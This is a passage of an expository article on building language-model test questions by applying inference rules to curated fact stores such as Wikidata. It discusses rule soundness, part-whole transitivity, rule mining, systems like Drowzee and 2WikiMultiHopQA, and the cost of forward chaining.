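# Generating Test Questions for Language Models by Logical Inference from Curated Facts

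## Facts, rules and derived questions

Testers can use logical inference to make test questions for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A computer program takes a database of facts that people have already checked, applies rules of inference to them and turns each new conclusion into a question. For example, if the database places Kyoto in the Kansai region and Kansai in Japan, the program can generate the question "Is Kyoto in Japan?" along with the expected answer, "yes". Nobody needs to write the questions or look up the answers, so a tester can make thousands of questions with little effort and make new ones when the database changes. Logic guarantees only that each expected answer follows from the stored facts.

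### Facts and fact stores

Here, a fact is a triple, a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Kyoto, located in, Japan). A fact store is a curated database of triples. Many authors call it a "knowledge base" or a "knowledge graph", the latter because one can draw subjects and objects as points and relations as arrows between them. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, distinguish simple statements, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", from quantified ones, such as "all capitals are cities". A triple can express the statement about Santiago, but the one about all capitals requires an ontology or a rule. From these two statements, a program can infer that Santiago is a city, even though nobody entered that fact.

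An ontology is a formal description of the classes and relations in a field. It consists of axioms that a program can reason over, such as "every city is a place" or "nothing is both a city and a region". Axioms like the second declare two classes disjoint. A program that works out what a set of facts and axioms implies is called a reasoner.

*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) sorts stores by how they are filled, into curated stores, collaborative ones and ones that programs fill automatically. Wikidata is collaborative. Anyone may edit it, and volunteers and their bots have been filling it since 2012. By October 2026 it described more than 123 million entities. DBpedia is filled by a program that converts the structured parts of Wikipedia articles, chiefly the "infobox" tables in the top corner, into triples. It had over 850 million triples in 2021. Volunteers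 write the mappings that combine names such as "birthplace" and "placeofbirth" into a single relation.

The Disease Ontology, a medical resource, is a curated store that describes classes of disease, whereas Wikidata mostly describes individual things. A typical statement in the Disease Ontology therefore has the form "every case of viral pneumonia is a case of pneumonia". In *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) used a version with 9,969 classes to generate 15,216 multiple-choice questions without manual annotation.

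### What "verified" can mean

People who build tests from such stores like to call the facts verified. The word covers several quite different practices.

In Wikidata, "curated" mostly means that a statement has a reference. A 2021 version of Wikidata's verifiability page requires a source for every statement. It also includes a disclaimer, which testers tend to overlook, that Wikidata is "not a database that stores facts about the world" but a collection of what sources report. The page uses the example of Germany's population, for which Wikidata gives the figure from a particular source, such as the World Factbook. A statement can therefore satisfy the policy and still be false if its source is wrong.

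Wikidata also falls short of its policy in practice. When it held about 1.1 billion statements, a quarter had no reference and another 6 per cent cited Wikipedia. Some of the gaps are harmless, since editors may leave common knowledge unsourced, as *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) points out. A reference that only records an import from another Wikimedia project does not meet the policy, and *SQuIREL* (2026), a proposed measure of how richly Wikidata describes an entity, leaves such references out of its score. Even a proper citation may fail to support its statement, so *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) calls for automatic checks that the cited documents support the facts.

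Review by other editors is a second safeguard in Wikidata. Volunteers can correct a bad statement, delete it or mark it as deprecated if they notice it, but they miss some errors. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, found entities in the wrong class and subclass links that were too general, which they attributed partly to the site's relatively loose editorial policy. Such errors matter more here than a misspelt name would, because inference rules follow these links.

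The Disease Ontology relies on expert curators. According to *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026), they must keep every written definition consistent with the class hierarchy, the links to other ontologies and the logical constraints. This is probably closest to what a layperson means by "verified". The work is so laborious that researchers now want language models to draft the definitions, which would complicate using those definitions to test language models.

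Finally, a program can check a store for consistency. If an ontology declares cities and regions disjoint and the store lists one place as both, at least one statement must be wrong. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, traced such contradictions to the statements responsible, and they describe Wikidata as containing many incorrect statements and inconsistencies. Consistency checks miss a false birthplace that contradicts nothing else in the store, and they can flag true statements when the constraint itself is wrong. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) reports a constraint that required every subject of the relation "towards" to be a transport stop. All 64 subjects violated it, including 28 veins, for which editors had used the relation to record the direction of blood flow.

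*Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that strict filtering can produce sets in which up to 98 per cent of the triples agree with human annotation, though it also discards many good triples. An error rate of 2 per cent is respectable for a database but more of a problem for an exam, since several questions may depend on the same triple.

All of this work concerns stored facts. When a program infers from two referenced statements that Kyoto is in Japan, the conclusion has no source of its own, and no editor or curator has reviewed or approved it. Its support comes only from the premises (the stored facts used to derive it) and the rule that joined them.

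### Rules, entailment and soundness

An inference rule is a pattern that yields a new fact whenever certain other facts are present. The rules here are Horn clauses, named after the logician Alfred Horn. Each is an if-then statement with any number of conditions and a single conclusion, which programmers write first.

`located_in(X, Z) :- located_in(X, Y), located_in(Y, Z)`

The capital letters are variables, the sign `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". So X is in Z if X is in some Y and that Y is in Z. The conclusion on the left is the head of the rule, and the conditions on the right are its body. In the procedure Hogan and colleagues describe for applying a rule, a program looks for values of the variables that turn every condition in the body into a fact in the store, then puts the same values into the head. Each variable in the head normally has to appear in the body too, because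 otherwise the new fact would contain a variable without a value.

Logic textbooks define a Horn clause as a disjunction in which at most one part lacks a negation. This is equivalent to the if-then form, because "not A, or not B, or C" means the same as "if A and B, then C". The head of such a rule is a single positive statement, so the rule can never conclude that somebody is either a father or an uncle, or that something is false.

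Premises and rules entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are all true. Hogan and colleagues make this precise using models. A model of the store is any conceivable arrangement of things and relations, however unrealistic, in which all the store's facts and rules hold. The store entails a fact if and only if the fact holds in every such model. This is written S ⊨ f, where S is the store with its rules and f is the fact. For example, the store entails that Kyoto is in Japan because this is true in every arrangement where Kyoto is in Kansai, Kansai is in Japan and the rule above holds.

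The definition takes the rules as given, and a program applies a bad rule as mechanically as a good one, so the rules need a separate standard. A rule is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. "Whoever was born in a country is a citizen of it" is a well-formed Horn clause, but it is unsound because many countries do not grant citizenship by birth alone. If it is added to a store of error-free birth records, the store will entail false claims of citizenship. Soundness also depends on the relation, since the pattern that works for "located in" fails for "friend of".

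Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that the store neither contains nor entails is false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is unknown if the store neither entails nor contradicts it. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* illustrates the difference with a store that has no triple linking the actor Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. The closed-world assumption implies that he did not appear in the film, while the open-world assumption allows that he may have. RDF, the standard format for publishing triples on the web, uses the open-world assumption. The choice mainly affects questions whose expected answer is "no".

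### Five facts and three questions

A small store is enough to show the method at work. The two people in it are invented and the places are real.

1. (Emi Hanazuka, born in, Kyoto)
2. (Kyoto, located in, Kansai)
3. (Kansai, located in, Japan)
4. (Emi Hanazuka, child of, Jun Hanazuka)
5. (Jun Hanazuka, born in, Kyoto)

Inversion reverses a relation, transitivity links a chain of facts that share the same relation, and composition combines different relations. Each rule produces a derived fact, which is then turned into a derived question with the expected answer "yes".

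| Rule | Stored facts behind it | Derived fact | Derived question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion: `parent_of(Y, X) :- child_of(X, Y)` | 4 | (Jun Hanazuka, parent of, Emi Hanazuka) | Is Jun Hanazuka a parent of Emi Hanazuka? |
| Transitivity: `located_in(X, Z) :- located_in(X, Y), located_in(Y, Z)` | 2, 3 | (Kyoto, located in, Japan) | Is Kyoto in Japan? |
| Composition: `born_in(X, Z) :- born_in(X, Y), located_in(Y, Z)` | 1, 2, 3 | (Emi Hanazuka, born in, Japan) | Was Emi Hanazuka born in Japan? |

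The composition uses the result of the transitivity step, so another rule can use a derived fact. In the same way, Fact 5 leads to the conclusion that Jun was born in Japan. Answers about both people therefore depend on Facts 2 and 3.

Anyone who marks a model wrong for answering "no" to the question about Emi's birth assumes that the conclusion follows, that the premises are true, and that the question means the same as the derived fact. A reasoner can establish that the conclusion follows, but not that Emi was born in Kyoto. If an editor confused her with a namesake and she was in fact born in Seoul, the program still validly derives that she was born in Japan, and a model that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong. The wording can also go wrong when the facts are right. "Is Emi Hanazuka from Japan?" sounds more natural than the question in the table, but a woman who left Kyoto as a baby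 and grew up in Lima might well say no.

Vaidya and colleagues are careful to call their answers correct only "with respect to the ontology's axioms". The answers follow from the axioms, but the curators are responsible for whether the axioms are true. They used a reasoner to confirm that the wrong options do not count as correct answers. To check the wording, they had to use another language model, which rated how faithfully the options in the Disease Ontology questions rendered the formal expressions. The average rating was 4.80 out of 5, which is high but does not prove that the wording is faithful.

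*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at the programming conference OOPSLA, describes a system of the same name that carries out the whole procedure. The system tests language models for "fact-conflicting hallucinations", which are statements that contradict established facts. It extracts triples from Wikipedia and Wikidata, derives new facts from them with inference rules, turns the derived facts into questions with expected answers, and compares a model's answer and stated reasoning with the facts. The extraction produced 1,647,206 triples about 54,483 entities, and the finished test had 7,200 questions in nine fields of knowledge. For six models from 2023, the share of responses that Drowzee classed as hallucinations ranged from 24.7 per cent (GPT-4) to 59.8 per cent. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues,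 2025) extends the system with rules about time and covers nine models.

The 2024 paper's example of transitivity shows how easily a valid inference can lead to an unsupported conclusion. The paper derives that the novelist Haruki Murakami is located in Japan from the triples that he is located in Kyoto and that Kyoto is located in Japan. The inference is valid, but Kyoto is Murakami's birthplace, which does not establish where he is now.

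Whether a test of this kind deserves trust depends on the answers to four questions. How many usable questions can a store of facts produce, and how much computing does that take? How often is the expected answer correct? When a stored fact is wrong, how many derived questions are wrong as a result? What do the derived questions cover, and miss, compared with questions people write by hand?

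## Which rules may be applied to which relations

Whether a rule is sound depends on the relation, so each relation needs a set of permitted rules before a program derives anything. A reasoner cannot choose these rules, because it will reverse "child of" as well as "married to" if a rule allows it. The permissions come from declarations that curators have put in the store, lists that testers write, or regularities that a program finds in the data.

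Most rules in use follow one of five patterns. In the table, r, s and t stand for relations, and C and D stand for classes.

| Pattern | Rule | Sound for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | `r(Y, X) :- r(X, Y)` | "married to" | "child of" |
| Inversion | `s(Y, X) :- r(X, Y)` | "child of" reversed into "parent of" | "child of" reversed into "father of" |
| Transitivity | `r(X, Z) :- r(X, Y), r(Y, Z)` | "component of" | "part of", when its sense shifts |
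| Composition | `t(X, Z) :- r(X, Y), s(Y, Z)` | a father's father is a paternal grandfather | a spouse's child is one's own child |
| Subclass inheritance | `r(X, D) :- r(X, C), subclass_of(C, D)` | "instance of" | "forbids" |

Applying the symmetry rule to a relation that isn't symmetric can produce false facts. For "child of", the swapped fact is always false, so anyone who checks a few results will notice. Errors with "admires" are harder to notice because the swapped fact is sometimes true, and a spot check may include only people who admire each other. Relations with similar meanings can also differ in symmetry. "Sibling of" is symmetric, but "brother of" is not, since Ben may be Anna's brother while Anna is Ben's sister.

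Inverting a relation is sound as long as the inverse is named correctly. Every relation has an inverse, because a triple can be read from either end. If A is a child of B, then B is a parent of A, but not necessarily A's father. A Horn rule also cannot have "father or mother" as its conclusion. If a store has relations for "father" and "mother" but not "parent", it therefore has no sound inverse for "child of" unless it also records B's sex and the rule includes that as a condition.

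Whoever writes a composition rule also chooses the relation in its conclusion, which is another possible source of error. Some conclusions are true by definition, such as that a father's father is a paternal grandfather, but others hold for most families but not all.

Subclass inheritance replaces the class in a fact with a broader class. Hamburg is a city and cities are human settlements, so Hamburg is a human settlement. The same step fails for "forbids", because a park that forbids dogs does not necessarily forbid all animals. It also fails if someone confuses "instance of", which links Hamburg to the class of cities, with "subclass of", which links cities to settlements. For example, an editor could reasonably record that "city" is an instance of "type of settlement". Chaining the two "instance of" links would then wrongly imply that Hamburg is a type of settlement.

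### Parts of parts

Transitivity causes the most trouble with "part of". A carburettor is part of an engine and the engine is part of a car, so the carburettor is part of the car. But although a violinist's arm is part of the violinist and the violinist is part of an orchestra, hardly anybody would call the arm part of the orchestra. In LibreTexts' *Part Whole Relations*, students of ontology meet a version of this stock puzzle about a musician's hands and have to decide whether the relation or the example is at fault.

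Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, give another example of the same puzzle. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but his arm is not part of the department. They explain this as an equivocation, since English uses "part of" for two relations. The arm is a component of Simpson, whereas Simpson is a member of the department. Once the two relations have separate names, the premises no longer share a relation, so transitivity does not apply.

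They distinguish six senses of "part of":

- a component of an object (pedal and bicycle)
- a member of a collection (ship and fleet)
- a portion of a mass (slice and pie)
- the stuff of an object (steel and car)
- a feature of an activity (paying and shopping)
- a place in an area (the Everglades and Florida)

The senses of "part of" differ in whether the part has a function that fixes its position, whether it is the same kind of thing as the whole, and whether it can be separated from the whole. For instance, a slice of pie is pie, but a tree is not a forest. They hold that transitivity never fails as long as an argument keeps to one sense. For example, Simpson's finger is part of his hand, and his hand is part of his body, so his finger is part of his body. For each of the 15 pairs of different senses, they give an example in which transitivity fails.

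Some of those examples are more convincing than others. Winston and colleagues reject the conclusion that a refrigerator is part of the house because it is part of the kitchen, and they deny that a tree in the Black Forest is part of Germany, but many readers would disagree. A tester does not have to decide who is right, because a question is useless in a test if competent speakers dispute its answer, whatever a theory of parts implies.

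Another of their examples shows why checking conclusions is a poor way to check a rule. If a head is part of a statue, and the statue is part of a museum's Etruscan collection, transitivity implies that the head is part of the collection. That may well be true, since museums do collect detached heads, but Winston and colleagues point out that it does not follow, because the premises leave open whether the head counts as an item in its own right. A tester who samples ten such conclusions and finds them all true therefore has very little evidence that the rule is valid.

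The philosopher Achille Varzi defends transitivity in *A Note on the Transitivity of Parthood* (2006). He grants that the arm is not a *direct* part of the orchestra and that a door handle is not a *functional* part of the house. But the handle contributes to the mass and shape of the house, takes up some of its space and perishes if the house does, so in the plain sense it is part of the house. On his view, the counterexamples all involve a narrower relation, "part of" plus some further condition, and that condition need not carry over from one link to the next.

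For question generation, the two accounts have much the same consequences, because the relations in a fact store are nearly always narrow. Varzi also points out that a narrower relation need not inherit transitivity or symmetry from a broader one. For example, "ancestor of" is transitive, but "parent of", which covers some of the same pairs, is not. A tester who finds that a broad relation is transitive must therefore check each narrower relation separately.

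The practical remedy is to store each sense of "part of" as a separate relation. Wikidata has "member of" as well as "part of", and if editors use "member of" consistently, a transitive rule for "part of" won't produce the conclusion that the arm is part of the orchestra. A tester still has to check how editors have actually used a relation, as with the veins filed under "towards" in Wikidata.

Mixed chains can still support a conclusion, only a weaker one. If a wheel is part of a bicycle and the bicycle is in a garage, then the wheel is in the garage, though it is not part of the garage. Winston and colleagues rank the relations, with class inclusion at the top, parthood below it and spatial inclusion at the bottom, and they propose that a mixed chain supports only the lowest relation that occurs in it. As a rule for a program, the garage case becomes:

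`located_in(X, Z) :- part_of(X, Y), located_in(Y, Z)`

This works for wheels, but not for every triple that a store might hold under "part of". Winston and colleagues list "Belgium is part of NATO" as an example of a component, and note that the members of an organisation belong to it in a non-physical sense. If a store also gives NATO's location as Brussels, where it has its headquarters, the rule implies that Belgium is in Brussels.

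### Declarations in the store

The simplest case is a store that already states which rules apply to its relations. OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, lets the curators who define a relation also declare it symmetric or transitive, name its inverse, or state that a chain of two relations implies a third. A reasoner applies these axioms without further instruction, so what it derives follows from the store without the tester adding any rules.

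OWL also lets curators declare a relation such as "parent of" asymmetric, which means that it never holds in both directions. A reasoner will then report a contradiction if a rule or careless edit makes two people each other's parent. If a relation has no symmetry declaration, its curators may have judged it not to be symmetric, or they may never have considered whether it is. A cautious tester doesn't reverse the relation in either case, and so loses some good test questions.

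Wikidata's declarations are looser. Each relation has its own page, where editors can record its inverse or classify it as transitive or symmetric. They can also add a constraint that reports missing reverse statements, such as when a husband's page links to his wife's but hers does not link back. Wikidata does not itself use these declarations to derive new facts. The declarations describe how the relation is supposed to behave, and volunteers can change them. A tester who turns them into rules is relying on a few editors' opinion of a relation that thousands of others have used.

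A mistaken declaration affects more of the store than a mistaken fact, such as one person's birthplace. If "part of" is wrongly declared transitive, the error affects every chain of parts.

### Drowzee's labels

Many testers write their own list of which rules apply to which relations. This works well for a small set of relations, since it is easy to see from the meaning of "spouse" that the relation is symmetric. A large store has hundreds of relations, and listing rules for each is laborious, so testers may be tempted to sort the relations into groups and assign rules to each group.

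Drowzee, introduced in the previous section, has used both methods. For the 2024 version, Li and colleagues kept a dictionary of symmetric relations, which still hold when subject and object are swapped. Their example is "different from", since the novelist Haruki Murakami is different from the judoka Haruki Uemura and Uemura is different from Murakami. They note that symmetry adds no new knowledge on its own and is mainly useful within compositions. The dictionary is a sensible method because someone has considered each relation in it, and the system doesn't treat any others as symmetric.

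In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues sort relations into three groups by the grammar of each relation's name: noun phrases, such as "place of birth" and "genre"; passive verb phrases, such as "killed by"; and active verb phrases, such as "follows" and "replaces". They apply symmetry and transitivity to the noun phrases, inversion to the verb phrases, and a negation rule to all three groups. They call these rules "sound strategies" for deriving facts.

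Applying symmetry and transitivity together to "place of birth" produces false claims. The paper's example is the triple that gives Barack Obama's place of birth as Honolulu. Symmetry turns it into the claim that Honolulu's place of birth is Barack Obama. Transitivity alone produces no false claims here, because no city in the store has a place of birth and so there is no second link to follow. But the reversed triples that symmetry adds provide many such links. The singer Bruno Mars was also born in Honolulu, so a program could go from Obama to Honolulu and from Honolulu to Mars, and conclude that Obama's place of birth is Bruno Mars.

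The grammar of a relation's name is almost no guide to its logical properties. "Spouse" and "child" are both nouns, but only "spouse" is symmetric, so the scheme permits a plainly unsound rule for "child". The label also depends on how someone happened to name the relation. If "spouse" were renamed "married to", it would move to the verb phrases and lose its symmetry, although the facts would be the same. "Located in" is the 2024 paper's example of a transitive relation, but by its grammar it belongs with the passive verb phrases, which do not get transitivity, so the scheme withholds a rule that usually works.

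The 2024 paper's template for noun phrases produces questions about whether two things "share" a relation. One published question is whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi took part in the same war. On a more charitable reading, the 2025 labels may be meant for relations of this kind, such as "has the same place of birth as". That relation is symmetric, and it is also transitive if everyone has only one recorded place of birth. But "genre", the paper's other example of a noun phrase, is not transitive even when read this way. A horror film may share a genre with a horror comedy, and the horror comedy with a romantic comedy, while the first and last films have no genre in common. Taking part in the same war is not transitive either, since a soldier who fought in both world wars shares a war with people who fought only in the first and with people who fought only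 in the second.

It is hard to tell how much this affected the actual questions, because Li and colleagues also write that, for simplicity, they assume the choice of rule is "predetermined". Their algorithm goes through the relations one by one and applies each relation's assigned rule to the stored facts. The grammatical labels may have done no harm if someone carefully matched rules to relations beforehand, but some expected answers are absurd if the matching relied on the labels alone. The matching determines whether the derived facts are true, and it happens before the algorithm starts.

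### Rules mined from data

A program can also look for rules in the fact store itself. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) presents a system of the same name that searches a store for Horn rules that fit its contents, so the user does not have to suggest any. The system tries combinations of relations, counts how often each candidate rule predicts correctly, and keeps the rules that score well.

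The difficulty is in deciding what counts as getting something wrong. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is merely unknown, so a store that contains only positive statements offers no counterexamples at all. AMIE therefore reports several measures that treat missing facts differently. Take the rule that spouses share a citizenship, which Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, use to test models after someone has edited a fact in them:

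`citizen_of(Y, Z) :- married_to(X, Y), citizen_of(X, Z)`

Suppose a fact store lists 100 married couples, each counted once, and gives exactly one citizenship for the first spouse in every couple. It gives the second spouse the same citizenship in 70 couples, a different one in 10, and none in 20.

The *support* of the rule is the number of cases in which the store contains all the conditions and the conclusion, here 70. A high support shows that the rule does not rest on two or three coincidences. *Standard confidence* is the support divided by the number of cases that meet the conditions, whether or not the conclusion is recorded. *Partial-completeness confidence* excludes from that count the cases in which the store has no value for the relation in the conclusion.

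| Second spouse's citizenship in the store | Couples | Standard confidence | Partial-completeness confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 70 | counts for the rule | counts for the rule |
| A different one | 10 | counts against it | counts against it |
| None recorded | 20 | counts against it | left out |
| Result | 100 | 70 / 100 = 0.70 | 70 / 80 = 0.875 |

Standard confidence in effect adopts the closed-world assumption, so every predicted fact missing from the store counts against the rule. The other measure uses the partial completeness assumption: if the store gives any value of a relation for a subject, it gives all of them. Under this assumption, a woman recorded as a French citizen has no other citizenship, while a woman with no recorded citizenship could be a citizen of any country. The assumption is reasonable for birthplaces but less so for citizenship, because people can hold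 two. Some of the 10 mismatches may be dual citizens with only one citizenship recorded.

Neither number shows that the rule is sound. One Frenchwoman who is married to a Japanese man and has no Japanese citizenship is enough to refute it. A confidence of 0.875 only means that the rule agreed with the store in seven of every eight cases where the store held a fact to compare it with. *AMIE*, the project's web page at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes mined rules as encoding "frequent correlations in the data", such as that people who have a child in common are frequently married.

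A frequency like this is useful for filling gaps in a database. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics tested AMIE for this purpose by mining rules from one version of the fact store YAGO and measuring, against a later version, how accurately they predicted facts missing from the first. An exam needs more reliable answers. If the tester applies the citizenship rule to the 20 couples with a gap, and they resemble the other 80, two or three of the 20 expected answers will be wrong, and the tester won't know which. If the tester also forgets to exclude the 10 known mismatches, 12 or 13 of the 100 expected answers will be wrong.

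The 20 couples may also differ from the other 80. Editors fill in some people's details more thoroughly than others', and the partial-completeness figure is based only on people whose details they filled in, whereas the tester uses the rule to infer new facts about people whose details are missing.

A rule can have a perfect confidence score and still be wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics has published the 30 top-ranked rules that AMIE mined from a sample of about 47,000 facts in YAGO2, a version of YAGO. One of them is that whoever was born and died in the same place lives there. Its standard confidence is 4.62 per cent and its partial-completeness confidence is 100 per cent. The figures differ because the store had no place of residence for the person in more than 95 per cent of the cases, and in the few remaining cases the residence matched. But a person can be born in Vienna,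 live in Buenos Aires for sixty years and return to Vienna before dying. The rule's present tense is a separate problem, which belongs with facts that hold only for a time. Another rule with a score of 100 per cent is that people live where their employer is located, which is false for many commuters. The minimum support for the table was two facts, so some of its perfect scores may rest on very few cases.

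A confidence threshold can also exclude a sound rule. If one person is another's father, the second is the first's child, provided that both relations have their usual meanings. But if editors have recorded only one in three of these "child" links, the rule's standard confidence is 0.33. A tester who kept only rules above 0.5 would discard this rule and keep the one about citizenship. Confidence depends on what editors happened to record as well as on the rule, so it cannot replace a judgement about what the relations mean.

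### Mined rules with a human filter

One compromise is to let a program propose rules and a person approve them. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, did this for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The model receives ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question and has to combine at least two of them to find the answer. The "inference questions" in the set rely on derived facts. For example, one triple states that Abraham Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and another that her father was James Hanks. A rule derives from these that James Hanks was Lincoln's maternal grandfather, and the question is who Lincoln's maternal grandfather was.

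Ho and colleagues started from the rules AMIE found, checked them by hand and adapted them to Wikidata's relations. They ended up with 28 rules, each a composition of two relations. Twenty-four are about family and four are about doctoral students and their advisers.

About a dozen of the 28 rules are true by definition, such as those for grandparents, grandchildren and parents-in-law. The others do not always hold. By one rule, the mother of a man's child is his wife. This is a slight variant of the "frequent" correlation from AMIE's project page, and it passed the human filter. By another, siblings have the same mother, which is false for half-siblings who share only a father. By a third, any child of a person's father is that person's sibling, but the child may be that same person. The rule for a spouse's child has the conclusion "child/stepchild", and its two premises do not determine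 which word is correct.

Ho and colleagues knew that some rules had exceptions, so they looked up each conclusion in Wikidata before using it. For example, the rule that people studied at the university that employs their doctoral adviser fails when the adviser has worked at several universities. The check keeps out false conclusions to the extent that Wikidata is correct. But it also means that every expected answer is already stored in Wikidata, so the rule only selects which stored facts to ask about. The check discards true conclusions that Wikidata lacks, which are the ones a rule could have added.

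Ho and colleagues rejected other rules for reasons unrelated to soundness. One would have derived a person's nationality from the country of their birthplace. That rule is unsound, as the earlier example about citizenship by birth showed, but they dropped it because Wikipedia's opening paragraph on a person usually gives the nationality, so a model could answer from that paragraph without combining information. The filter was meant to keep questions difficult, so it removed this unsound rule by accident and could just as easily remove a sound one.

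The form of the questions required a further restriction. "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" has a single correct answer only if Dambar Shah, a seventeenth-century king of Gorkha, had one grandchild. The rule establishes that Rudra Shah was *a* grandchild, but not that he was the only one. Ho and colleagues therefore used a relation only where Wikidata gave one value for it, so they generated no question about the grandchildren of a person with three recorded children. This again relies on the closed-world assumption, since a person with one recorded child may have had others whom nobody entered. A yes/no question, such as "Was Rudra Shah a grandchild of Dambar Shah?", would not have needed the restriction.

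This left 7,478 inference questions, just under 4 per cent of the set. Ho and colleagues attribute the small number to the requirement of a single value. The set contains more than eleven times as many "compositional" questions (86,979), which shows how much the need for sound rules limits the number of inference questions. A compositional question also joins two triples, but it spells out the chain, as in "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" The answer follows directly from the two stored facts. It doesn't depend on a rule that might be unsound, because the question does not replace "distributor" and "founded by" with a single new relation.

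The rule makes the question more natural. Inference questions average 8.4 words, against 11.4 for compositional ones, and a person might well ask "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" The model must also work out that a maternal grandfather is a mother's father, which the compositional version, "Who is the father of Abraham Lincoln's mother?", states outright. A tester who doubts that a rule is sound can safely keep the question by spelling out the chain of relations.

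## Computing derived facts and how their number grows

Once a tester has chosen the rules, a program works out what they entail. It can use forward chaining, which starts from the stored facts and derives everything that follows, or backward chaining, which starts from a question and searches for facts that support an answer. Either way, the rules can yield far more questions than anyone could use, and many of them test nearly the same thing.

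### Forward chaining

A forward-chaining program applies every rule wherever its conditions match, adds the conclusions to the store, and repeats until a round produces nothing new. With the inversion, transitivity and composition rules from the Hanazuka example, the program takes three rounds on the five stored facts.

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | (Jun, parent of, Emi), (Kyoto, located in, Japan), (Emi, born in, Kansai), (Jun, born in, Kansai) |
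| 2 | (Emi, born in, Japan), (Jun, born in, Japan) |
| 3 | none |

The process must end because these rules never introduce a new name. Five entities and four relations allow only 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 triples, so the program eventually runs out of facts to add.

In round 2, the plain version repeats every derivation from round 1, and in round 3 it repeats all of round 2. It therefore takes 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 rule applications to derive six facts. The semi-naive version uses only combinations that include at least one fact from the previous round, so it never applies a rule to the same premises twice. It needs 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 applications.

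Eight is still more than six, because different premises can lead to the same fact. Emi's birth in Japan follows from her birth in Kyoto and also from her birth in Kansai, since both places are in Japan. Inversion causes similar duplication. If a program turns "has part" into "part of" and then applies the inverse rule again, it only gets back the facts it started with. *Column-Oriented Datalog Materialization for Large Knowledge Graphs* (Urbani, Jacobs and Krötzsch, 2015) describes a program that detects and skips such repeated inversions. On a database about cultural heritage, this cut the running time from 3,169 seconds to 684.

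### Backward chaining

Prolog, a programming language based on Horn clauses, works backwards from a question. To answer whether Emi was born in Japan, it first looks for that triple in the store. The triple isn't there, so Prolog tries the composition rule, which requires a place Y such that Emi was born in Y and Y is in Japan. Fact 1 gives Kyoto as Y. No stored fact places Kyoto in Japan, so Prolog tries the transitivity rule, and Facts 2 and 3 meet its conditions. Prolog answers "yes" without deriving anything about Jun. The search also produces a list of the premises behind the answer, which helps in finding questions that depend on the same facts.

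If someone queries the same program about whether Kyoto is in Peru, it never returns an answer. It follows the links as far as Japan, finds no stored fact about what Japan is in, and applies the transitivity rule. The rule's first condition also requires finding what Japan is in, so Prolog keeps applying the rule until the memory is full. A tester can prevent this by rewriting the rule so that its first condition accepts only stored links, although the search can still repeat endlessly if the links form a loop. Some Prolog systems also offer "tabling", which records the queries already in progress.

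Forward chaining gives the tester a complete list to draw questions from, while backward chaining is better for checking a single candidate. A tester can also restrict forward chaining to facts about a chosen entity. *Rule Rewriting Revisited* (2026) describes a way to rewrite rules so that a program discards irrelevant facts early. In tests that included transitive chains in Wikidata, the rewriting took a few milliseconds and made some rule systems faster by orders of magnitude.

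### How fast derived facts multiply

Suppose n places form a chain in which each lies inside the next. Recording the chain takes n − 1 stored facts. By transitivity, each place lies inside all the later ones, so there is one fact for each pair of places, or n(n − 1)/2 in total. Subtracting the stored facts leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 derived facts.

| Places in the chain | Stored facts | Derived facts | Semi-naive rule applications |
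|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 36 | 120 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,851 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 498,501 | 166,167,000 |

The last column grows with the cube of n because the rule applies once to every set of three places. In the longest chain, the program derives 998 times that the first place is in the last, once through each place in between. *Modular Materialisation of Datalog Programs* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2018) avoids most of this work by requiring one of the two premises to be a fact that the transitivity rule did not produce. On a simple chain, the program then derives each fact once.

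Chains of locations are rarely long. If a village is in a municipality, the municipality in a province and the province in a country, only two more facts about the village's location can be derived, that it is in the province and that it is in the country. A million such villages would yield about two million derived facts, which a computer can easily handle.

DBpedia links each Wikipedia category to broader ones, and these links form long chains and loops. In a loop, transitivity relates every entity to every other and to itself. Adding one link from the end of the 1,000-place chain back to its start would raise the number of derived facts from 498,501 to 999,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimised Storage for Datalog Reasoning*, report that applying transitivity to DBpedia's "broader" relation alone gives 8.5 billion facts, which would take an estimated 510 gigabytes of memory.

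Composition grows differently. It joins two relations at a middle entity, and every incoming link can combine with every outgoing one. An entity with a incoming and b outgoing links therefore yields up to a × b derived facts, so a few heavily linked entities, or hubs, can supply nearly all of them. Take a rule behind questions like Drowzee's about Karbyshev and Bernacchi, who took part in the same war:

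`same_war(X, Z) :- fought_in(X, Y), had_participant(Y, Z)`

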